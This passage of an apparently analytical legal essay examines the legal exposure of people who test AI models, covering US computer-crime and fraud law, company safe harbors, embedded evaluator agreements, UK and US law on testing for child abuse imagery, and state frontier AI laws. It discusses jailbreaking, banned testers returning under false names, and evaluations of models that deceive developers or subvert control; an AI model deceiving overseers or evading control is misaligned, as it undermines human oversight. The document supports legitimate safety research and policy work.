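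State prosecutors do not have to follow federal policy, and some state laws are broader than the CFAA. Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer and then take or use its data without permission. The Ninth Circuit has applied this to people who logged in with valid passwords and misused what they found, so the argument that won Van Buren his case may fail in the state where several of the largest AI companies are based. Washington State excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of access "without authorization". This protects researchers more firmly against state charges there than federal policy does against federal charges, but only if their research concerns a security flaw.

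The policy governs only CFAA charges, so testers could still be prosecuted for wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A person who obtains a deal by lying can commit fraud without intending any financial loss. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a contractor that had lied about a supplier to win painting jobs, even though it did the painting. The banned tester could therefore face a fraud charge for opening a second account under a false name, even after paying full price for it. The AI company could easily show that the false name mattered, because it had just banned the person using it. It would be harder to show that the tester was after the company's money or property, since a tester mainly wants evidence of how the model behaves. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answers, or the computing time they use, would count as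 property.

A later administration can also reverse a policy of not prosecuting researchers without asking Congress, as WSGR noted. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so under a new policy they could charge researchers for tests run while the old one was in force. The researchers could argue that the government had misled them, but not that the law had changed, because only the policy would have changed.

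The policy appears to still be in force. The department has moved its 2022 announcement to an archive with a warning that the information may be outdated, but archiving a press release does not repeal the instructions it announced. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, treated the policy as current in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, published in early 2026. She said it had given security researchers comfort but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department how the policy applied to AI systems and had not received further guidance. The computer crime section's letter in the 2024 copyright proceeding did not change the rules for charging researchers.

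### What AI companies promised

Most of these difficulties disappear if an AI company authorizes a test. In early 2024 Longpre and colleagues examined what permission seven developers gave: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main AI system, they recorded what access outsiders could get and whether the company ran a research program, paid for reports of security bugs or offered a legal safe harbor. They also checked whether the company disclosed how it enforced its usage rules, gave users reasons for enforcement decisions and heard appeals. They added accounts from informal discussions with colleagues, but acknowledged that these were skewed because they left out people who had been deterred from the research altogether.

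Several companies had safe harbors, but these covered conventional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. The same companies' rules prohibited jailbreaking a model or prompting it for hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so their safe harbors would give little protection to a researcher they wanted to sue. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

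Researchers who tested Meta's open-weight Llama 2 had no account for Meta to ban, but they could still lose their license if they used the model's output in litigation over intellectual property. That made it awkward to use Llama 2 to study whether models reproduce copyrighted work, one of the questions outsiders most wanted to investigate.

According to Longpre and colleagues, this uncertainty affected what research people did. Some chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Others showed their findings only to close contacts. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programs. These reports don't show how common such choices were, but they are consistent with the incentives, because a researcher whose other projects depend on the same account has a lot to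 lose from one provocative experiment.

The study called for companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal one would stop companies from suing over good-faith research, including research on bias and harmful output, and keep them from being the sole judges of good faith. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts, either by letting trusted universities and nonprofits vouch for them or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the study found the limits of those terms unclear. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), which three of the study's contributors then wrote for policymakers, pointed out that Congress encourages protections for security research but not for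 AI safety research.

Two years later, the leading companies still preferred testers they had picked. OpenAI invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities and pays for some of the reports. For broader red-teaming, it has a network of outside researchers, whom it vets through applications and assigns to projects as it sees fit. CyberScoop reported that some members took part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

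Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it, covers people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities to report. They may do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This limit suits conventional security bugs, which a researcher can often prove with one successful attempt, but a study of bias may need thousands of prompts because a single unfair answer could be a fluke. Researchers must also keep quiet about what they find until the company notifies them, although Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

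### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) offered a standard alternative, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which organizations that use its platform to receive reports of flaws can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over the authorized work. The safe harbor covers tests for unintended output, ways around safety measures and other faults specific to AI, so a tester doesn't have to present a bias problem as a security flaw.

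Calling research "authorized" may protect researchers more than promising not to sue them, because prosecutors can ignore that promise. If a system's owner has permitted a test, neither the owner nor a prosecutor can show that the access was unauthorized. Authorization doesn't protect researchers from laws that apply regardless of the owner's permission, such as those that make certain images illegal to create.

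HackerOne also rejects the "sole discretion" approach. It advises that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that the two sides should look to accepted practice if they disagree. It also advises that a company should not later withdraw protection from research that qualified for it. That last rule addresses a weakness in the Justice Department's policy, which gives researchers no assurance about what a later administration will do.

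But no company has to adopt the framework. When a customer sets up a new program, HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default, but the customer has to select the one for AI. Selecting it does not widen the list of systems that the program covers, so a company could display the AI safe harbor badge while leaving out its most important model. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that does not mean it has adopted the AI safe harbor.

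A company that adopts the safe harbor can authorize tests only of AI systems it owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model. The bank can authorize tests of its own service, but it cannot change the model company's terms. If the model company objects, the bank has promised to support the researcher, which is useful but does not give the researcher immunity. The same is true if the objection comes from someone whose private data or copyrighted work turns up in the tests. HackerOne's announcement mentions limited exemptions from terms of service but does not promise that a researcher's account will stay open.

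### Access for evaluators the companies choose

In the autumn of 2026 two companies went much further for a small number of people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, were receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them moved into Anthropic's offices, with internal tools much like those its own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact certain categories of sensitive information. The categories are set in advance, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

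OpenAI followed in November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements gave less. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce described its access as "not comparable" to what Altman had promised. Its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They can see models' raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations, and OpenAI decides whether they may see anything more.

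Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explained that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, but he welcomed the choice of all four groups and that OpenAI had acted without being forced to.

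Each agreement limits what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication and to remove confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, but it can request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public findings could leave out the newest and most capable models. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them.

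The assessors won the right to describe these restrictions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and Apollo can do the same when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement. In early December, Apollo disclosed that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, possibly too much to allow a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Readers of the eventual report will therefore know that a lack of bad news may reflect limited access.

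Critics also object to OpenAI's control over whom the assessors may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read staff's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

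Anthropic also removed passages from a METR report on the company. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and estimated that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the removed passages. On December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply them, saying they could help other developers speed up. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reason is plausible, but the company under examination still decided what to withhold.

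Evaluators chosen by a company have its permission, so they face little risk of CFAA liability or an account ban while they stay within the agreed scope. The agreements don't extend that permission to anyone else. The tester with the second account needs it more than METR's staff do but is less likely to get it, because companies choose evaluators partly for their reputation and can screen them first. OpenAI, for example, must approve each person Transluce sends.

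Outsiders have one advantage over the chosen evaluators because they don't have to show the company their findings before publication or let it redact them, unless they accepted such terms in return for a safe harbor or a reward. Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it hopes for broader access in early 2027, though the details aren't settled. A student who has already lost an account has no such reason and can publish a finding the same day.

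## Testing AI models for illegal sexual images

A company's permission to test its systems does not make it legal to commit a crime during the test. This limit matters most when testers check whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. If the model does, the test has created an illegal image, and anyone who saves it possesses one, even if they had a good reason for testing.

Governments still want somebody to run these tests. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The charity found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If developers cannot lawfully test a model before releasing it, offenders may discover that it can produce abuse images before the developers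 do.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a new offence and a separate power to protect testers. Some testers will be better off, but others may lose a freedom they had before.

### The law before the Act

British law already made it illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, making one carries up to ten years in prison. Someone charged only with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason. Someone charged with making an image must prove that making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. Generating an image counts as making it, so a tester would usually need this narrower defense.

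English judges have been wary of people who say they had such images for research. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a university lecturer said he had collected indecent photographs of children for academic work, and the magistrate did not accept that as a legitimate reason. On appeal, the High Court said the central question was whether a defendant was a genuine researcher with no alternative to possessing the images or was using research as a pretence. Someone testing an AI model might satisfy a court on that question, but only after an arrest, a search of their computers and probably a trial.

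Offenders take ordinary AI models and train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the altered models. The old law did not ban these models, which the Home Office factsheet described as "not currently illegal" in May 2026. Researchers could therefore keep one to study, as long as they did not also possess or create illegal images.

### The image-generator offence

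Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes that gap for England and Wales, and sections 73 and 74 do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. Section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images or for helping to create them. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. The maximum sentence is five years, and an offender sentenced to at least a year in prison also goes on the sex offenders register. The offence also applies to what UK nationals and companies do in other countries, so British researchers cannot avoid it by working abroad.

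The definition protects most developers better than any of the defenses do. An ordinary image model was not made for creating abuse images, even if an offender could misuse it, so its developer and users should fall outside the offense without having to prove anything. The Home Office's promise that the offense "will not criminalise AI developers" is broader than the statute, which has no exemption for developers as a group. The protection depends on how courts interpret "for use". If the phrase refers to the maker's purpose, a researcher who alters a model to find out how easily offenders could do the same has a reasonable argument that the definition doesn't cover it. If it refers to what the altered model is suited to do, the researcher may have made a generator that the offense covers.

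People who do fall within the definition need one of the defenses below, and must prove it.

| What the accused must prove | Use to an outside tester |
|---|---|
| Somebody sent them the generator unasked, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time | Covers accidental receipt, but not a decision to obtain a generator and study it |
| They did not know or have cause to suspect that the thing was a generator | Very little, since a tester usually has that suspicion |
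| They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | Possibly useful |
| They belonged to an intelligence agency and acted for one of its functions | None |
| They worked for the communications regulator, Ofcom, or assisted it, and acted for its online safety functions | Useful only to testers who work with Ofcom |

Parliament could have required prosecutors to disprove the section 72 defense, as it did for a defense in section 92 of the same *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 92 creates an offence of deterring somebody from reporting child abuse, with a defense for people who were only discussing the timing of a report in the child's interests. Defendants need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt. Section 72 has no such rule. On its ordinary reading, a researcher has not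 proved the defense if the jury finds an honest and a dishonest explanation equally likely.

### Whether the crime-prevention defense covers testers

The crime-prevention defense is worded fairly generously. It covers anyone who acts "for the purposes of the prevention, detection or investigation of crime" anywhere in the world, and the accused does not have to be a police officer or hold a government permit. Unlike the 1978 Act's defense for making images, it does not require the act to be necessary. A researcher who examines a generator so that websites can recognize and block copies of it would have a strong case.

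Other researchers would find it harder to qualify. Measuring how many models offenders have altered, or publishing a paper on why safeguards fail, may eventually prevent crime, but a court could find the link too remote or decide that the main purpose was academic. Researchers would be safer if they recorded their crime-prevention purpose before starting and had an arrangement with the police, but few academics outside this specialty have such an arrangement.

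The defense also applies only to the generator, so a researcher could be allowed to have it but still risk prosecution for testing it. If a test produces an abuse image, the prosecution can bring a charge under the 1978 Act, where the researcher would have to prove necessity.

Prosecutors might also argue that because Parliament created a separate defense for testing, it must have thought that the crime-prevention defense did not cover tests. Testers have a good reply in the government's factsheet, which describes the purpose of the separate defense as "testing to determine the capabilities of the models to prevent future crime" and so treats testing as a form of crime prevention. The separate defense can also apply to many offences besides the one in section 72, so Parliament had other reasons to create it. But the Act lacks a sentence stating that the testing power leaves existing defenses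 unaffected, which would have removed the doubt.

### The technology testing defense

Section 111 allows a minister to make regulations that create defenses for testers the minister has authorized, but the section itself does not protect anyone. Testing includes investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether the technology can be used to create it. The second kind of testing matters to mainstream developers because it covers ordinary models that nobody designed for abuse.

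The bill originally had a narrower power. Clause 63 would have let ministers authorize tests to investigate image generators, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament. In November 2025 the government replaced it with the present version. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, described the change as covering tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent as well as child abuse material (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). In the Lords, he presented it as a defense for authorized people (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

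Section 112 lists the offences from which the regulations can protect testers. They include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, creating a fake intimate image of an adult, and sending indecent material over a public network. The list needs to be long because one test can involve several offences. A tester who runs a model on a rented server might make an image there, send it across the internet and possess it on a laptop, so a defence to only one of those acts would be of little use.

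The list in section 112 omits some offences. One is the offence in section 99 of the same Act, in force since June 29, 2026, of making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images of adults. An authorized tester who adapts such a tool or passes it to a colleague would therefore have to rely on section 99's own defenses. The list also omits a new offence of possessing pornography in which a participant appears to be under 16, although that offence has a "legitimate reason" defense. Ministers can add offences by regulation, but they cannot use this power to deal with a company's breach of contract claim.

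Ministers will have wide control over authorized testers. The regulations can attach conditions, let ministers add more case by case, and allow them to change, suspend or withdraw an authorization. The regulations can also impose fees to recover the government's costs and create criminal offences, punishable with a fine, for testers who breach the conditions. A charity that stored test results on the wrong server could therefore commit an offence that applies only to authorized testers. Strict storage rules are sensible for this material, but fines for minor mistakes might discourage cautious organizations from applying.

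The Act does not specify who must receive an authorization, or on what grounds ministers may refuse one. According to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government's November 2025 announcement, ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the aim was to let them assess models before release. The government also planned an expert group on safe testing. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) described the group's tasks as protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks of illegal images and supporting researchers who might find the work distressing.

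Kerry Smith, the chief executive of the IWF, welcomed the measure, saying it "could be a vital step" towards safer products. Other campaigners wanted more. Section 111 permits tests but does not require any, so a developer can avoid learning what its model can produce by not applying to test it.

### Who gains and who loses

Section 111 has been in force since June 29, 2026, but the government does not appear to have made any regulations under it. Without regulations, nobody can be authorized to test, so nobody can use the defense. Section 72 was not yet in force in the official text as of August 2026. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers choose the start date for provisions without a fixed one, and they had not set a date for section 72.

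If section 72 takes effect before anyone can obtain an authorization, researchers who keep altered models for study will have to delete them, find a role with Ofcom or rely on the crime-prevention defense. Ministers could avoid this by making the testing regulations first and leaving enough time to consider applications.

Once both parts are working, staff at an authorized developer will be better off than before the Act. When they test an ordinary model for abuse images, they will have a defense written for that purpose and will no longer have to prove that each image was necessary to prevent crime. An outside tester running the same test without authorization will be in the same position as before, because creating the images was already a crime. The researcher with the altered model will be worse off, because holding it used to be lawful and will now require a permit or a defense that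 the researcher must prove.

That loss may be justified. The ban on generators targets people who make and sell tools for abusing children, and few would give it up to spare a few researchers some paperwork. But the defense frees those researchers from a restriction that the same Act imposed, so it should not count as a gain for them.

An authorization also differs from the permission that American computer law requires. Under section 111 a minister decides, and the Act does not require the consent of the company whose model is tested. Ministers could authorize a university to examine a model that its developer would rather keep from outsiders. But if the model runs only on the company's servers, the university would still need access, and the company could close its account.

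### Federal law and state exceptions in the United States

No American federal law protects people who test AI models for child sexual abuse material. Federal law bans possession of a computer-generated image that is indistinguishable from one of a real child in a sexual act. A separate statute bans obscene images of children even if the children do not exist, and producing such an image carries a minimum sentence of five years. Neither law has an exception for research or safety testing.

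Both have an affirmative defense for people who possess fewer than three images. They must have promptly and in good faith taken reasonable steps to destroy the images or reported them to law enforcement, without keeping them or showing them to anyone else. This fits somebody who opens an unexpected email attachment, but hardly fits a tester, who may need many attempts to measure how often a model fails and must keep some record of the results. The defense also covers only possession, so it does not help with a charge of producing the images.

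The Constitution gives testers little more protection. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge that a man had possessed obscene AI-generated images at home, because the Supreme Court has long protected the private possession of obscene material. The government appealed the dismissal. The judge let the charge of producing the images go ahead, and a tester who prompts a model to create such an image would face the same charge.

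American law is less of an obstacle to tests involving adults. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing intimate images of people, including fake ones, without their consent, so a tester who keeps a result private does not violate that ban. In the UK, merely creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is an offence. Testers in either country can avoid these offences by getting the adult's consent, but neither a child nor a parent can consent to an abuse image of the child.

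Some states have tried to protect testers. Arkansas's law on this material has an exception for testing, which can prevent a state charge there but not a federal one, because a state cannot authorize what Congress has forbidden. The exception also doesn't bind other states, so a company with testers in Arkansas and California would need to check both states' laws. OpenAI has proposed a safe harbor for states to adopt, which would have the same limit. If every state passed one, testers would be free of state charges but would still have to trust federal prosecutors not to charge them.

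Federal prosecutors are unlikely to charge a well-known AI company over a careful safety test that it reported promptly. But company lawyers have to consider the penalty as well as the odds of prosecution, and few would approve a test that could send an employee to prison for five years. A state exception might increase a company's legal risk if its managers mistake it for full protection.

### Proposals for federal protection

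Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, has worked with colleagues on the legal risks of this testing. She has suggested limiting immunity to AI companies' employees and contractors. These people are easy to identify, and their employers can check their backgrounds, control where they work and keep records of what they produce. If someone claims to be a tester, investigators can ask the company. The limit would also protect the testers whose work could have the most immediate effect, since developers can change a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

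Congress would have to pass such an immunity. The Justice Department could act sooner by issuing a "comfort letter", a written assurance about how it intends to treat this testing. The letter could be modeled on the department's 2022 charging policy for security research. It would reassure company lawyers but, like that policy, would not bind later administrations or state prosecutors. A federal letter and a state safe harbor would therefore each cover some of what the other leaves out.

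A related bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim would offer developers conditional legal protection for screening their training data for abuse images. Developers train image models on enormous collections of pictures from the internet, and some of those collections have contained such images. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford reported that one widely used collection, LAION-5B, included links to more than a thousand confirmed examples. A developer that searches its data may discover that it possesses abuse images, which gives it a reason not to search.

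That would remove a reason for willful ignorance, but it would not protect tests of the finished model. A model trained on clean data may still be able to combine what it has learned about children and about sex, and only a test of its output would show whether it does. A developer that relied on the bill could clean its data but still could not lawfully check whether the cleaning had worked. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

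### The case for tight limits, and its cost

A broad good-faith defense would create a danger here that it does not create in ordinary security research. People who collect abuse images already have a strong motive to invent an innocent explanation, and "I was testing the model" would be an easy one to prepare. An offender could keep notes, write up some results and even report a flaw or two. Prosecutors would then have to disprove the claimed motive, using evidence that might look much the same for a researcher and an offender. If testers had to get permission first, police could instead check whether a suspect was on the list of approved testers.

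The images can also do harm even if the tester is honest. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to altered models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. Testing one of those models could create a new abuse image of a real person, who would have no say in it. Each additional tester is also another possible source of leaks. These are good reasons to require secure storage and prompt deletion, and to keep the number of testers small.

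These reasons are weaker when used to justify letting only companies and their contractors do the testing. Employees may find a fault, but managers may release the model anyway. A contractor may need the company's approval to publish and may want another contract. Independent testers are the most likely to embarrass a negligent company because they can tell the public that it ignored a warning. Under Pfefferkorn's limit, they would have no immunity and would still risk prison.

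Outsiders could still study images that offenders have already posted, through organizations with legal authority to handle them, or report their suspicions about a model to the police or the developer. But proving a suspicion would be a crime, so the developer could dismiss it as unproven. Outsiders also could not check whether the developer's fix had worked.

The British power offers a better compromise in theory. Ministers could authorize a few university laboratories and charities that do not depend on AI companies for money or access, and hold them to the same storage rules as everyone else. But section 111 does not require ministers to do this, and it includes no criteria for applicants, no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. A refused applicant could seek judicial review, but a court would normally consider only whether the refusal was lawful, and could not grant the authorization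 simply because it thought the laboratory deserved one. The fees may also favor large developers, which can easily afford them, over a charity or a doctoral student.

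## Outside testers under American frontier AI laws

The British Act gives ministers a way to authorize outside testers. The frontier AI laws that California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have enacted since September 2025 focus instead on developers, requiring them to publish safety plans, report accidents or protect employees who speak up. None of the four laws makes it an offence to test a model or protects outside testers from the legal claims and account bans they already faced.

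### What the laws require, and of whom

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It covers any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, are "large frontier developers". They must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

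A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on government bodies to check their claims.

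New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the state's RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Illinois's SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two. Connecticut's governor signed Public Act 26-15 on May 27, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Most of the act's 74 pages concern other matters, such as companion chatbots, and its section on frontier developers covers only whistleblowers.

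| Law | Main requirements for frontier developers | When they apply | Highest main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plan, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Safety plan, a report with each new model, incident reports within 72 hours, registration with the state | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
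| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus audits and whistleblower protection | Registration from January 2027, safety plan and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whistleblower protection | Since October 2026, with an internal reporting channel due by January 1, 2027 | $1,000 per violation |

These laws place all their duties on developers, and the penalties are civil. In California, New York and Illinois, the main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A researcher does not violate any of these laws by jailbreaking a model, opening a second account after a ban or publishing an embarrassing result.

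The laws do not remove any existing legal claims against outside testers. California, New York and Illinois each provide that the new duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Those rights include a company's right to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or for breach of contract, so a banned tester who uses a second account faces the same legal risk as before. Good faith is a defense in all three laws, but only for developers. A company that makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is not liable if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

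Testers chosen by a company get a small indirect benefit. Under all four laws, giving someone access to a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it, and Illinois also excludes access for research. A developer in California can therefore let a university examine an unreleased model without first publishing the report that a release would require. This removes one excuse for refusing access but does not require developers to grant it.

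California, New York and Illinois also require a channel through which the public, including outside testers, can report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Few of the testers' findings would qualify. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke. If a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, that finding does not count as an incident, even though the danger is serious.

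New York's original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), could have made things worse for a banned researcher. It counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If the researcher got weapons advice out of a model, the developer might have had to report it to the attorney general and homeland security officials within 72 hours. The amendments dropped that category of incident.

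### New York's exemption for universities

Of the four states, only New York explicitly exempts researchers. As amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the RAISE Act does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions that shares computing power, and an associated institute.

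The exemption frees these institutions from the whole RAISE Act, including the safety plan, incident reports and registration. It doesn't affect any other law, so it doesn't protect a banned researcher at Columbia University from a CFAA claim.

The exemption leaves out nonprofit evaluators such as METR, journalists, commercial red-teamers and people who work alone. It also leaves out universities in other states, even though the law reaches any frontier model that operates partly in New York. The original text excluded accredited universities in any state from the definition of "large developer" while they did academic research. The amendments narrowed that exemption, and MIT and Princeton lost it.

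Universities lost very little, because they have no duties under the law unless they train a frontier model. Training one on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at typical efficiency, would take about eight years. Several of the richest universities take in billions of dollars a year, so the revenue threshold would not protect them, but the computing threshold does. State universities may not need an exemption, since the law's definition of a "person" refers to nongovernmental organizations.

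The exemption could still matter in a few unlikely situations. A badly drafted sentence lets the state fine "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without registering, and the law never defines that term. This might worry a laboratory that runs a downloaded model, although a court would probably limit the fine to large frontier developers, since only they have to register. A New York university could simply cite its exemption, but a nonprofit would have to argue that the fine doesn't apply to it. The exemption could also matter if the state uses its power to add reporting requirements by regulation, or if universities one day pool enough computing power to cross the threshold.

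If a university trained a frontier model and then sold it, the original act would have made the buyer responsible as the large developer, provided the buyer received the full intellectual property rights and the university kept none. A company could not have escaped the act by having an exempt university train a model and then buying it outright, but a license that left the university with some rights would have avoided the rule.

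The amended law defines a frontier developer as somebody who trained the model, so a company that bought a finished model from a university might have no duties for it. A large frontier developer must renew its registration when a model's ownership changes, but the law does not make the new owner a developer. This gap will matter only if a university trains a model large enough for the law to cover, or if one company sells a model to another.

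New York's exemption for universities changes almost nothing for outside testers, and it is unlikely to hurt the people it omits. A nonprofit that has never trained a frontier model is not a frontier developer, with or without the exemption. A company would therefore probably fail if it argued that New York must have meant to cover nonprofit researchers because it exempted only universities.

### An authorized test under three definitions of "cyberattack"

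The state laws raise a different problem for people who use AI models to test other systems. Three of the four states require large developers to plan for cyberattacks their models might carry out. If the definition of an attack includes tests a system's owner has approved, a developer has a reason to treat security professionals like criminals.

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to try to break into its network. The firm starts an AI agent on Friday evening, and nobody checks on it until Saturday morning.

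Michigan's HB 4668 has the broadest wording. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) quotes one of the risks the bill says large developers must manage: "A cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, points out that this wording does not depend on who authorized the access. The hospital's test might count even if a person had directed every step and used the model only to sort the results. The firm could answer that nobody "attacks" a network whose owner has hired them, but the wording does not settle the point. The bill was not law in August 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends this month. A similar Illinois bill, HB 3506, had been in committee since April 2025.

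California, New York and Illinois count a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A test that a person directs is clearly outside this wording. The hospital's overnight test is harder to classify because nobody was watching while the agent worked, but the firm chose the target and set the limits, which may be enough oversight. None of the three laws defines "cyberattack", so the firm would again depend on its ordinary meaning.

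California came close to adopting Michigan's approach. In July 2025, SB 53's list of dangerous capabilities included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Legislators helped security testers by removing the reference to assistance before they passed the bill.

Connecticut keeps the requirement that no human meaningfully oversees the model and also defines "cyberattack". The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines it as gaining access "without authorization" or beyond what was authorized, and also impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. The hospital authorized its test, so the test is not a cyberattack even if the agent crashes a server. If the agent strays onto a supplier's network and only reads files there, the access is unauthorized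 but still not a cyberattack, because the agent has not impaired anything.

| Definition | A person directs the hospital's test | The agent works overnight with permission | The agent strays and crashes a supplier's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably an attack |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not an attack | Unclear | Probably an attack |
| Connecticut | Not an attack | Not an attack | Probably an attack |

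Even if the answer is "an attack", the firm has not broken any of these laws. Their definitions describe risks for developers, and the risk must also reach the threshold for deaths or damage.

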